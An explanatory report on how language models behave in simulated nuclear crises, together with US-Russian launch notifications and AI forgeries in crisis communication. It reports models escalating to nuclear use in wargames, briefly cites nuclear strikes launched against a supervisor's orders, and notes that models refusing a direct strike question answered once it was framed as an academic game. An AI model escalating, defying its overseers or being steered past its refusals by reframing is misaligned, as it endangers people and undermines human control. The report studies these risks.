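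The critique's main target is Payne's use of random accidents. Any move at or above 125 had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, and accidents never made a move milder. With a 10 per cent chance per move, a game with twenty such moves has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of the actual games had one. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a set of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Accidents happen in real crises too, but these ones inflate any count of how often the models chose to escalate.

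Payne's scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that defeat would end the nation's independence and that all options must be considered. Destroying the enemy's capital could win the game, unless both sides did it on the same turn. A model that escalates under these instructions may simply be playing the game well.

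The rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game ran for forty turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in the same scenario, so the models differ, even if the rules exaggerate how violent they all are.

### What a deadline did

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and won six. In its six appearances without a deadline, it reached 450 once and lost every game against another model. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 in 1,000 chance that all eight appearances with a deadline would be among the nine that reached 450. That figure is rough because two of the six appearances without a deadline were the two sides of a single game.

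The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The games with deadlines also had the most frightening scenarios, including the one that recommended striking first. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back even in that scenario in earlier rounds, when nothing enforced the deadline. This is some evidence that the time limit mattered. Real crises usually have deadlines, and a safety test without one would have made this model look much more peaceful than it was.

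### Earlier tests and human experts

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4. Each model ran eight imaginary countries at once for fourteen turns, while a separate model described the consequences of each move. The researchers repeated each scenario ten times. They scored a peaceful act −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare, but escalation rose in sudden jumps that were hard to predict.

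A 2025 study of twelve later models, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Models designed to reason at length were no safer.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with more than a hundred national-security experts, who worked in teams, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game offered no nuclear options. The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts', but could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers asked directly for a decision or first had the model write out a discussion among team members. The simulated team members barely engaged with each other's arguments, and giving them different backgrounds had little effect, so a leader who asked one model to argue both hawkish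 and dovish positions might get less debate than expected.

### Newer models, and a larger test

The largest test so far, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the data company Scale AI, had milder results than Payne's. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

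No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's test, where it reached 450 in every game with a deadline. In this test, where it faced one question at a time and had nothing to win, it almost never chose nuclear use.

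The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked once would see only one of those answers, with a reasonable-sounding explanation. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers were not necessarily more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

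Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a state should cooperate with arms control agreements. How warlike a model was in a crisis did not predict its answers. GLM-4.7 and Gemini advised against cooperating about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Many of the refusals may therefore have occurred because the models could only answer yes or no. Adding the same option made much less difference in the escalation scenarios, where the models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers.

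Advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference could be a bias, or it could be a fair reading of each state's policy, since models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model's country of origin made little difference. The two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose them least often.

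One informal test suggests that the enemy's nationality can matter even more. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that the only way to save 1,000 of their own civilians was a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 tries when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 tries when playing the United States against China, but never when playing China against the United States. The weapons in this scenario were conventional, the samples were small, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. Still, if both governments used a model that did, they would get systematically different advice about the same situation.

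### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, is less sure of the cause. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Schneider as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

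League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, suspect that the escalation comes from how the games are designed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. They also acknowledge that their games differed from Payne's in both the players' goals and the lack of a menu of moves, so they can't tell which difference matters.

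Other experiments also find that instructions make a large difference:

- *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a non-nuclear dispute over Greenland. Text that primed them to think about coercion made all eight more escalatory, and text about norms made them much less so.
- *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, with two simple changes that needed no retraining, and substantially reduced escalation.
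- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Some effects are smaller. In the benchmark, adding a sentence that said the nation's survival was at stake, then one that raised a nuclear strike as an option, increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for two other models. It had no clear effect on the remaining five. A short addition to a single question probably influences a model less than a goal that applies for a whole game.

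If instructions can make a model more cautious, a government can easily reduce the danger. It can also increase the danger by accident. For example, an anxious official might naturally type "Find a way to win before Friday", which combines a goal with a deadline.

### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RAND game with human players and imaginary machines, set in a future East Asian crisis in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed how much freedom they gave the machines in order to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The report concludes that deterrence now requires people and machines to understand each other, as well as people to understand other people. This was a single game about conventional forces, and its machines were weapons rather than advisers.

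CSIS ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. In its crisis games, the organisers randomly varied how much AI the rival great power had. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which mostly combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI is enough to make people reckless. The games provide little evidence about AI advice, because the players were reacting to the rival's AI.

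Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that participants in a series of RAND exercises wanted faster AI analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a plan prepared in advance. So officials may well ask for AI help in a crisis. But no published nuclear game seems to have compared human teams that had an AI adviser with teams that did not, or tested whether a hotline between the teams would undo the effect of bad advice. Without such a game, researchers can only guess how a model's recommendation would affect a leader's decision.

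### From a game to a real crisis

Models may not treat these exercises as real. In the study that used Japanese, several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when researchers asked directly, but all nine answered once the researchers called it a move in an academic game. This is a reason to doubt that the games predict what a model would advise in an actual war. The refusals may also be a weak safeguard, since a military planner could present a real question as an exercise, perhaps without meaning to deceive the model.

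Models may also repeat history instead of thinking about the situation at hand. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so models have no such history to repeat, only theory and fiction, and researchers have no real outcomes to check the models' advice against.

Human leaders also have something to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and that a model reasoning abstractly may lack any equivalent. Leaders also have advisers who argue with them, generals who may object, and more than one day to change their minds. All of this could keep them from following bad AI advice, though a frightened leader short of time might welcome a confident answer.

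League and Dawson point out that running the same game a thousand times with one model measures its tendencies precisely but can't show whether those tendencies are wrong. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that when a model is both player and umpire, it decides what a state attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military plans without an auditable case that they are safe, and that for now they should be used to expose failures in AI advisers.

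Simulated crises are fairly good at revealing dangerous behaviour in AI models. If a model threatens to destroy cities in a single game because a deadline is near, that proves it can happen and gives officials good reason not to rely on that model without further tests. A hundred peaceful games would not prove that it can't happen, since the next crisis might contain the one instruction that changes the model's behaviour. The games also don't measure the probability that AI advice would cause a nuclear war.

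League and Dawson propose starting with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying whether the model is given a goal and whether it is given a menu of moves. If the violence disappeared whenever the model set its own goals, most of the earlier results would reflect the design of the games. A second experiment, with human teams who could accept the advice, reject it or telephone the other side, would be slower and more expensive but would show more about how a real government might behave.

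## US-Russian risk-reduction centres and the loss of routine notifications

A leader who receives an alarming report from an officer or a machine can check it against what the other side announced in advance. Washington and Moscow exchange many of these announcements through two risk-reduction centres, which they agreed to set up in 1987. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

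### How a launch notice travels

Watch officers staff the American centre around the clock. In 2020 they worked in six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, and exchanged messages with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and several international bodies. Most messages have a fixed format and a deadline. Under the START I protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists, for example, each side had 30 days after every six-month period to send new figures for its forces. If some of the figures hadn't changed, it could send a statement saying so.

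The original link was a secure fax line over two satellite circuits. According to the U.S. State Department's text of the 1987 agreement, the machines scrambled each page with random data from floppy disks, using keys that the two embassies delivered. Later the two sides agreed to replace the faxes with scanned files.

In early March 2026 the United States test-fired an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California. The notice for a launch like that travels roughly as follows:

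1. The US Air Force sets the date, the launch area and the area where the test warheads should land, usually near Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.
2. The American centre sends these details to Moscow in English at least 24 hours ahead. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay needs no second message.
3. Operators at both ends coordinate over a separate text channel, which lets them check that the message has arrived and leaves a printed record.
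4. The Moscow centre translates the notice and passes it to the officers who watch Russia's satellites and radars.
5. When the missile takes off, those officers compare what they see with what the notice told them to expect.

Without a notice, officers might mistake a single missile for the first of many, or suspect that it carried a warhead meant to explode high over Russia and blind its radars. A notice doesn't prove that the launch is innocent, since a government could announce a test and use it as cover for an attack. But the notice would explain only one missile, launched from one place at about the expected time.

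### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. On their screens the rocket resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. They reported it, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Yeltsin said this was the first time. Within minutes the officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

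Analysts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good, a single missile would have been an odd way to start a war, and there is no good evidence that anyone advised Yeltsin to launch. The incident is better evidence of how notices can fail than of how close the world came to war. Norway did send a notice, but it was not passed from one Russian ministry to another, the equivalent of step 4. A message to the Moscow centre at least arrives inside the Ministry of Defence. The 1988 launch agreement would not have helped, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile.

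### Which messages have stopped

The centres first handled two kinds of launch notice and added other notifications as governments signed new agreements. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), for example, each side announces one large exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

| Agreement | What the messages report | Position in December 2026 |
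| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Test launches towards the other country | No end date |
| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Launches that could endanger ships or aircraft | Renews automatically |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections and compliance | Ended in 2019 |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | In use |
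| Strategic exercises agreement, in force from 1990 | One major exercise a year, 14 days ahead | No end date |
| Treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | Numbers and locations of troops and equipment | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| START I, 1991 | Nuclear forces and their movements | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Observation flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
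| New START, 2010 | Nuclear forces, their movements and inspections | Messages stopped in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

New START produced by far the most traffic in recent years. By early 2023 the State Department had counted more than 25,000 notifications in both directions since 2011, or about 2,000 a year. The Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* gives a much lower figure of "hundreds" a year. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*, describes nearly daily messages about force movements, which also suggests a lower total, though the official count includes other kinds of message too.

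Russia stopped sending these notices when it suspended New START in early 2023. At first it was unclear whether launch notices would stop as well. On 30 March, ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reported that launch notices would continue under the 1988 agreement, although Ryabkov would not say whether it covered every test that New START had covered. On 1 June the United States stopped telling Russia about the status and location of its own weapons. Two days later Ryabkov said both sides would keep sending launch notices, according to TASS.

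The treaty's expiry in February 2026 therefore stopped very few messages that were still being sent, but it made the wider exchange harder to restart. Two months earlier, Gottemoeller had pointed out that the two presidents could restart it without negotiating anything, because the treaty was still legally in force, the formats were familiar and experienced teams were in place. After the treaty expired, they would need a new agreement, or at least a new political promise.

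Launch notices have continued. Moscow confirmed that Washington had given notice of a Minuteman test in November 2025 (CGTN, 2025) and of another in March 2026. After the March test, Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026). Russian officials have little reason to give Washington undeserved credit, so their statements are good evidence that American notices are arriving.

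Russia's best-known recent notice concerned a real attack, the November 2024 strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik. Ryabkov said Moscow had notified Washington shortly beforehand (TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well*), and the Kremlin put the warning at 30 minutes. The Oreshnik's range is too short for the 1988 agreement to have required notice, but this notice may have mattered more than most because the missile can carry nuclear warheads and had never been used before.

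### The centres and other lines in 2026

The American centre is now called the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that by late 2024 it also handled messages about chemical weapons and international cyber incidents. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that budget cuts at the State Department reduce the department's capacity for arms control, but their effect on the centre's staffing is unclear.

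President Reagan set up the US centre by directive in March 1988. A bill before Congress, H.R. 8086, would write it into law and have it report to the under secretary for arms control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A summary of the bill on congress.wiki mentions round-the-clock operation and staff who know Russian and Mandarin, which was not among the centre's six languages in 2020.

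Less is known about the leaders' hotline. Putin's spokesman said in November 2024 that a secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russian officials have since repeated their commitment to nuclear crisis communication, but this doesn't establish whether anyone has used the line. Trump and Putin have other ways to talk, and they met in Shenzhen in November.

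On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to resume a high-level military dialogue that had been suspended since 2021, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Senior officers can use it to raise concerns, but it is a poor substitute for thousands of routine messages because an officer first has to notice something and decide that it is worth a call.

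### Less context for warning software

Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) warns that without regular dialogue, governments may misread routine military activity as preparation for an attack. It adds that most existing arrangements for reducing nuclear risk were not designed with AI, cyber operations and space systems in mind. AI could make the loss of notifications more serious, because software that monitors a rival's forces will flag activity that looks unusual, and a notification is often the quickest way to learn that the activity is routine.

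Suppose software flags 200 unusual launcher movements a year, and a threatening one occurs once in ten years. If notices explain 95 per cent of the innocent movements, about 10 alerts a year remain unexplained, and the chance that any one of them is real is about 1 per cent. Without notices, analysts have to investigate all 200, and the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, because an unannounced movement no longer stands out. Analysts might start ignoring the alerts, or a nervous government might treat too many as real.

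Notices could also help to train the software, because a message confirming that a convoy was going for repairs gives engineers a correctly labelled example of what a repair trip looks like from space. For movements since 2023, engineers have had to rely more on analysts' guesses.

No public evidence shows that either effect has caused a false alarm. The launch notices, which are the most useful for missile warning, are still in place. Most of the lost information is about where weapons are and what condition they are in, so its absence is more likely to distort a slow judgement about Russian or American intentions than to make a radar crew mistake a test for an attack. Better satellite analysis might replace some of that information.

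### Ukraine, expiry or AI

The war in Ukraine best explains why the New START messages stopped. The AI race was already under way, but Putin made resuming them conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. *Is There a Future for Arms Control* (Ryabkov, April 2026) gives a long list of reasons for the collapse of arms control, which includes Golden Dome, NATO's expansion and weapons in space but not AI.

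Concern about AI was probably not Russia's main reason for stopping the notifications. Russia might have worried that American software could combine its notices with satellite images to locate its mobile launchers. But Moscow offered to resume them if the United States ended its aid to Ukraine, which would not have removed that risk. Russia had also stopped sending data under the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, long before the present AI race.

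According to the Arms Control Association, the United States also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The two countries had met three times under Biden.

### Restoring notices and bringing in China

The Quincy Institute proposes restoring notices of nuclear force movements and exercises, and adding transparency measures for weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. Critics of extending New START object that Russia has a long record of breaking agreements and that limits constrain the United States while China expands its arsenal. The second objection hardly applies to notices, which don't limit forces. The first is more serious, because a false notice could be worse than none. But satellites can check many notices about movements, and a government caught lying would lose credibility it needs in a crisis. The larger obstacle is probably Russia's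 refusal to treat arms control separately from its other disputes with Washington.

Washington has tried to get more countries to announce their launches. China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific on 6 July 2026 and reportedly gave the United States little advance notice. China did inform several countries and restrict shipping and aircraft around the test area, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). On 11 August the United States and forty other countries called for advance notice of long-range missile and space launches. Their statement, published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry, refers to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 members that China has not joined.

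Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal as unrealistic and muddled, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. The ministry added that the appeal was not aimed at Russia, which belongs to the Hague Code and already exchanges notices with Washington. The United States has also proposed launch notices and a crisis communication system among the five recognised nuclear powers. The State Department said in May that these ideas had not yet gained consensus.

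China does not seem to object to launch notices as such. It has an agreement to exchange them with Russia, and the Russian parliament extended that agreement to 2030, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement Entered into Force*. India and Pakistan, which fought as recently as 2025, also have one. A similar US-China agreement would reveal very little to Washington about where China keeps its missiles, so it should be easier for Beijing to accept than notices about force movements.

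### Notices about AI

The 1971 agreement already covers some dangerous AI failures. It requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI fault that made a warning system display nonexistent missiles could qualify, whatever caused the fault. An experimental AI system that escaped its developers' control and broke into foreign computers would fit the agreement less easily, although the centre's work on cyber incidents provides a starting point.

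The 1987 agreement lets the two governments add new kinds of message whenever both consent. Either can also send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill, so Washington could already tell Moscow about an AI incident without amending the agreement. Planned events, such as a large test of autonomous drones near a border, would be the easiest to add because they have a set date and place, as missile tests do.

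Accidents are harder to report because, for the first few hours, officials may not know what went wrong or whether a company, a hacker or a software fault was responsible. They would also have to decide how serious an error must be before they report it, and a military that admits its warning software has failed reveals a weakness to its rival. The centres were not meant to manage crises, so a government facing a fast-moving AI failure might do better to call the other side's leaders or commanders directly.

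## Forged messages, machine speed and AI aids in crisis communication

A leader who contacts a rival in a crisis needs the other side to receive the message, believe it and act on it. AI can interfere with some of these steps much more easily than others.

### The steps of a crisis message

Suppose the president of State A wants to tell State B that an explosion near B's border was an accident.

| Step | How AI could interfere | What limits the danger |
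| --- | --- | --- |
| A's president decides to send a message | Bad advice, or forged reports that make B look set on war | Other advisers and sources |
| The link carries it | Helping hackers to find flaws in the equipment | Backup routes |
| B's staff authenticate it | Imitating a voice, a face or a writing style | Secret keys, or calling back on a known number |
| B's staff translate it | A wrong word or a missing condition | Human translators who have the original text |
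| B's leader believes it | Forgeries elsewhere that make everything look doubtful | Earlier contacts and independent evidence |
| B's leader acts on it | Automated systems that have already responded | Limits on what those systems may do alone |

Crisis communication can fail at the first step even without AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had agreed in 2004 to set up a hotline between their foreign ministries to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an American think tank, found no public sign that either side used a hotline after the accident.

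A reserved text link's biggest advantage over an ordinary phone is authentication. In a typical modern design, both ends hold a secret key that couriers delivered in advance. The sender's machine combines the key with the message to calculate a short code, and the receiver's machine repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a word, the two codes won't match. With a 128-bit code, a forger who guesses has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, however well the message imitates the president's prose.

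The forger could instead steal the key, break into the terminal or trick an authorised operator into sending a false message. AI could help with all three, so forging a message on such a link is hard but not impossible. A voice call without these checks offers much less protection, because the listener has to judge whether the caller sounds right.

### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (CBS News) reports the State Department's view that the impostor used AI-generated text and voice messages and probably wanted access to information or accounts.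 The department warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July (Fortune, 2025).

Signal's encryption stops anyone between the two phones from reading a message, but it doesn't prove who opened the account. Users can choose almost any display name, and the impostor's looked like an official email address. A minister could have exposed the fraud by calling the US embassy. There is no public sign that any of the ministers was taken in, and the impostor does not seem to have been trying to start or worsen a crisis. But the incident shows that a forger can directly reach senior officials who are used to doing business on commercial apps.

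Seeing the caller is no longer a reliable check either. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how swindlers used a fake version of Singapore's prime minister on a Zoom call to help them take US$3.8 million.

### A working hotline between India and Pakistan

On 8 May 2025, the day after India began missile strikes on Pakistan, a video circulated in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman appeared to regret the loss of two JF-17 fighters. The footage came from a press conference the previous December, and the voice was almost certainly artificial. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, ran the video through a detection tool, which rated the sound 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated and the footage 3 per cent. By then the television channel News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the video and the *Times of India* had reported the admission as fact. Both later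 withdrew or rewrote their reports, as did at least two other news outlets.

AI made an existing misinformation problem worse. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) found that much of the false material was old or unrelated footage, and some came from video games. Only 73 of the 437 misleading X posts the centre examined carried a correction from other users.

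The hotline between India's and Pakistan's directors-general of military operations still worked, though not instantly. At 12:37 on 10 May, Pakistan's high commission in Delhi asked for a call, according to The Federal's *‘Indus treaty in abeyance until…’*. India's Foreign Ministry blamed the delay on technical trouble at the Pakistani end and on the Indian general's schedule. The generals spoke at 15:35 and agreed that firing would stop at 17:00, the Hindustan Times reports. India soon accused Pakistan of breaking the truce and complained in another hotline message, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The generals spoke again on 12 May, five hours later than planned, and confirmed the ceasefire.

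Regular calls probably helped. Open's *The All-Weather Hotline* describes a routine call every Tuesday, even in bad times, so each office knows how the other works. A fake video on X can't easily disrupt that relationship. But as far as outsiders know, nobody tried to forge a message on the line itself, so its resistance to forgery is untested.

It is also unclear how much the hotline contributed to the ceasefire. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports Trump's announcement that American mediation had secured it. India insists that the two generals settled the terms themselves, after Indian strikes had forced Pakistan to stop.

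### Software that moves faster than a phone call

Automated cyber defences could escalate a dispute before anyone has time to call the other side. Suppose State A's software detects an intruder in a military network and disables the computers it came from. State B's software classifies this as an attack and disables something in return. If each move takes five seconds, the two systems make twelve moves a minute.

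A call takes much longer, mainly because of the people involved. When India and China discussed a military hotline, Beijing first had trouble identifying an officer equivalent to India's director-general. It then asked for 48 hours' notice of any call, delivered through its embassy, according to ThePrint (2017). Indian officials thought this defeated the purpose of a hotline. Chinese officials have also left calls from their American counterparts unanswered.

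| Delay | Length | Moves at one every five seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A call that connects quickly (assumed) | 5 minutes | 60 |
| From Pakistan's request to the generals' conversation, 10 May 2025 | 2 hours 58 minutes | 2,136 |
| From the same request to the agreed end of firing | 4 hours 23 minutes | 3,156 |
| The notice that China wanted from India | 48 hours | 34,560 |

Real programs would probably run out of useful moves long before the thousandth, and there is no public record of such an exchange between nuclear powers. The early moves are a more realistic danger. If the twentieth move disabled a network that also carried data from B's radars, B's leaders would lose part of their warning system within two minutes, before A's president could explain anything.

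A limit in the software might solve this, though a faster telephone wouldn't. If each side's program had to stop for human approval after ten moves, the exchange would pause within 100 seconds. This is one form of the "firebreaks" that Kimball has proposed. However, a state that adopted the limit alone might leave itself exposed, and neither side could easily check the other's software.

### Dismissing a genuine message

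Once forgeries are common, people can also reject genuine messages as fake. This helps anyone who wants to deny the truth, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes actual deepfakes, which make people believe something false, from "perceived" ones, which give them a reason to reject something true.

On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a press conference amid rumours of his death. A trick of the light made one hand seem to have six fingers, and social media users concluded that Israel was using an AI double. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, repeated the false claim. Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, but viewers called that video fake too, arguing that his coffee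 should have spilled.

*What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one detection tool rated the coffee-shop video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while others gave the opposite result. Better evidence came from outside the video. The café published its own photographs, and its interior matched earlier pictures. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, counts 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" in nine days. On 15 March, Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive. The wording may have been a taunt, so it is weak evidence that Iranian commanders doubted he was alive.

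In March 2022, a crude deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender. He quickly posted a real video, and few people seem to have been fooled. Netanyahu's real videos, by contrast, started new rumours, perhaps because AI had improved so much since then.

In a nuclear crisis, doubt about whether public statements are real could be dangerous. On 28 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, because a diplomatic message would have taken hours. A leader who posted a video today might have to wait while the other side checked that it was real.

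Suppose that for every genuine ceasefire offer, a government also receives one forgery through channels without secret keys. Its staff accept 95 per cent of the genuine offers and 10 per cent of the forged ones. An offer that they accept then has about a 90 per cent chance of being genuine. If there are twenty forgeries for each genuine offer, and the staff are just as good at spotting them, the chance falls to about a third:

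0.95 / (0.95 + 20 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

A leader would then have good reason to distrust even the offers that passed the check. Almost no forgery gets through on a reserved link, so the number of attempts hardly matters there, and such links become more valuable as forgeries spread.

### What experiments have found

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. The participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 after the denial, but at 3.0 after the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was fake after reading the denial.

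That second effect explained only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage. Much of the rest may have come from the harm an apology does, but the experiment cannot show whether it did, because nobody saw the video without a statement. Earlier American experiments reviewed by Grohmann and colleagues compared denial with silence. False denials worked against written reports of a scandal, but the results for video were inconclusive.

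None of these experiments involved a government receiving a message from an enemy. Unlike ordinary voters, a president has intelligence agencies that can check a suspicious video. But a president who doesn't want to accept an offer may welcome an excuse to call it fake.

A NATO exercise in late 2025 was closer to a real military decision, and the planners made the opposite mistake. They were experienced, and they received accurate reports along with a fabricated news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action against a fictional region because of the video, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells software to detect them, and it doesn't give the number of participants. The exercise is some evidence that military experience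 doesn't protect people from a convincing fake, but it doesn't show how often they would be fooled.

### AI as translator and assistant

On the original hotline, each side wrote in its own language and the receiver had to translate. In October 1962, before the hotline existed, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. Machine translation could now produce a draft in seconds, leaving human translators more time for doubtful phrases. When Khrushchev told Western diplomats in 1956 "we will bury you", the English was a fair literal translation, but he apparently meant that communism would outlast capitalism. Two independent translation systems might alert staff to such a phrase by translating it differently, though systems trained on the same texts might produce the same wrong version.

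AI summaries could help staff with the volume of intelligence and news in a crisis, but they are riskier for a rival leader's own words. In a letter of 26 October 1962, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy answered the first letter publicly and dealt with Turkey in secret. Software that merged the two letters into a summary of the current Soviet position might have listed every demand correctly and still hidden the option of handling them separately. Most hotline messages are short enough for a leader to read in full.

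Authentication tools could also make public statements more credible. A leader's office could attach a digital signature to each video, which anyone could check with a published key. This would not have stopped people from claiming that Netanyahu was dead, because a signature proves only that the office approved the video. On 13 March, a fake screenshot circulated that showed Netanyahu's office saying it was trying to contact him. Signing would have exposed the fake if people had expected a signature and noticed that it was missing.

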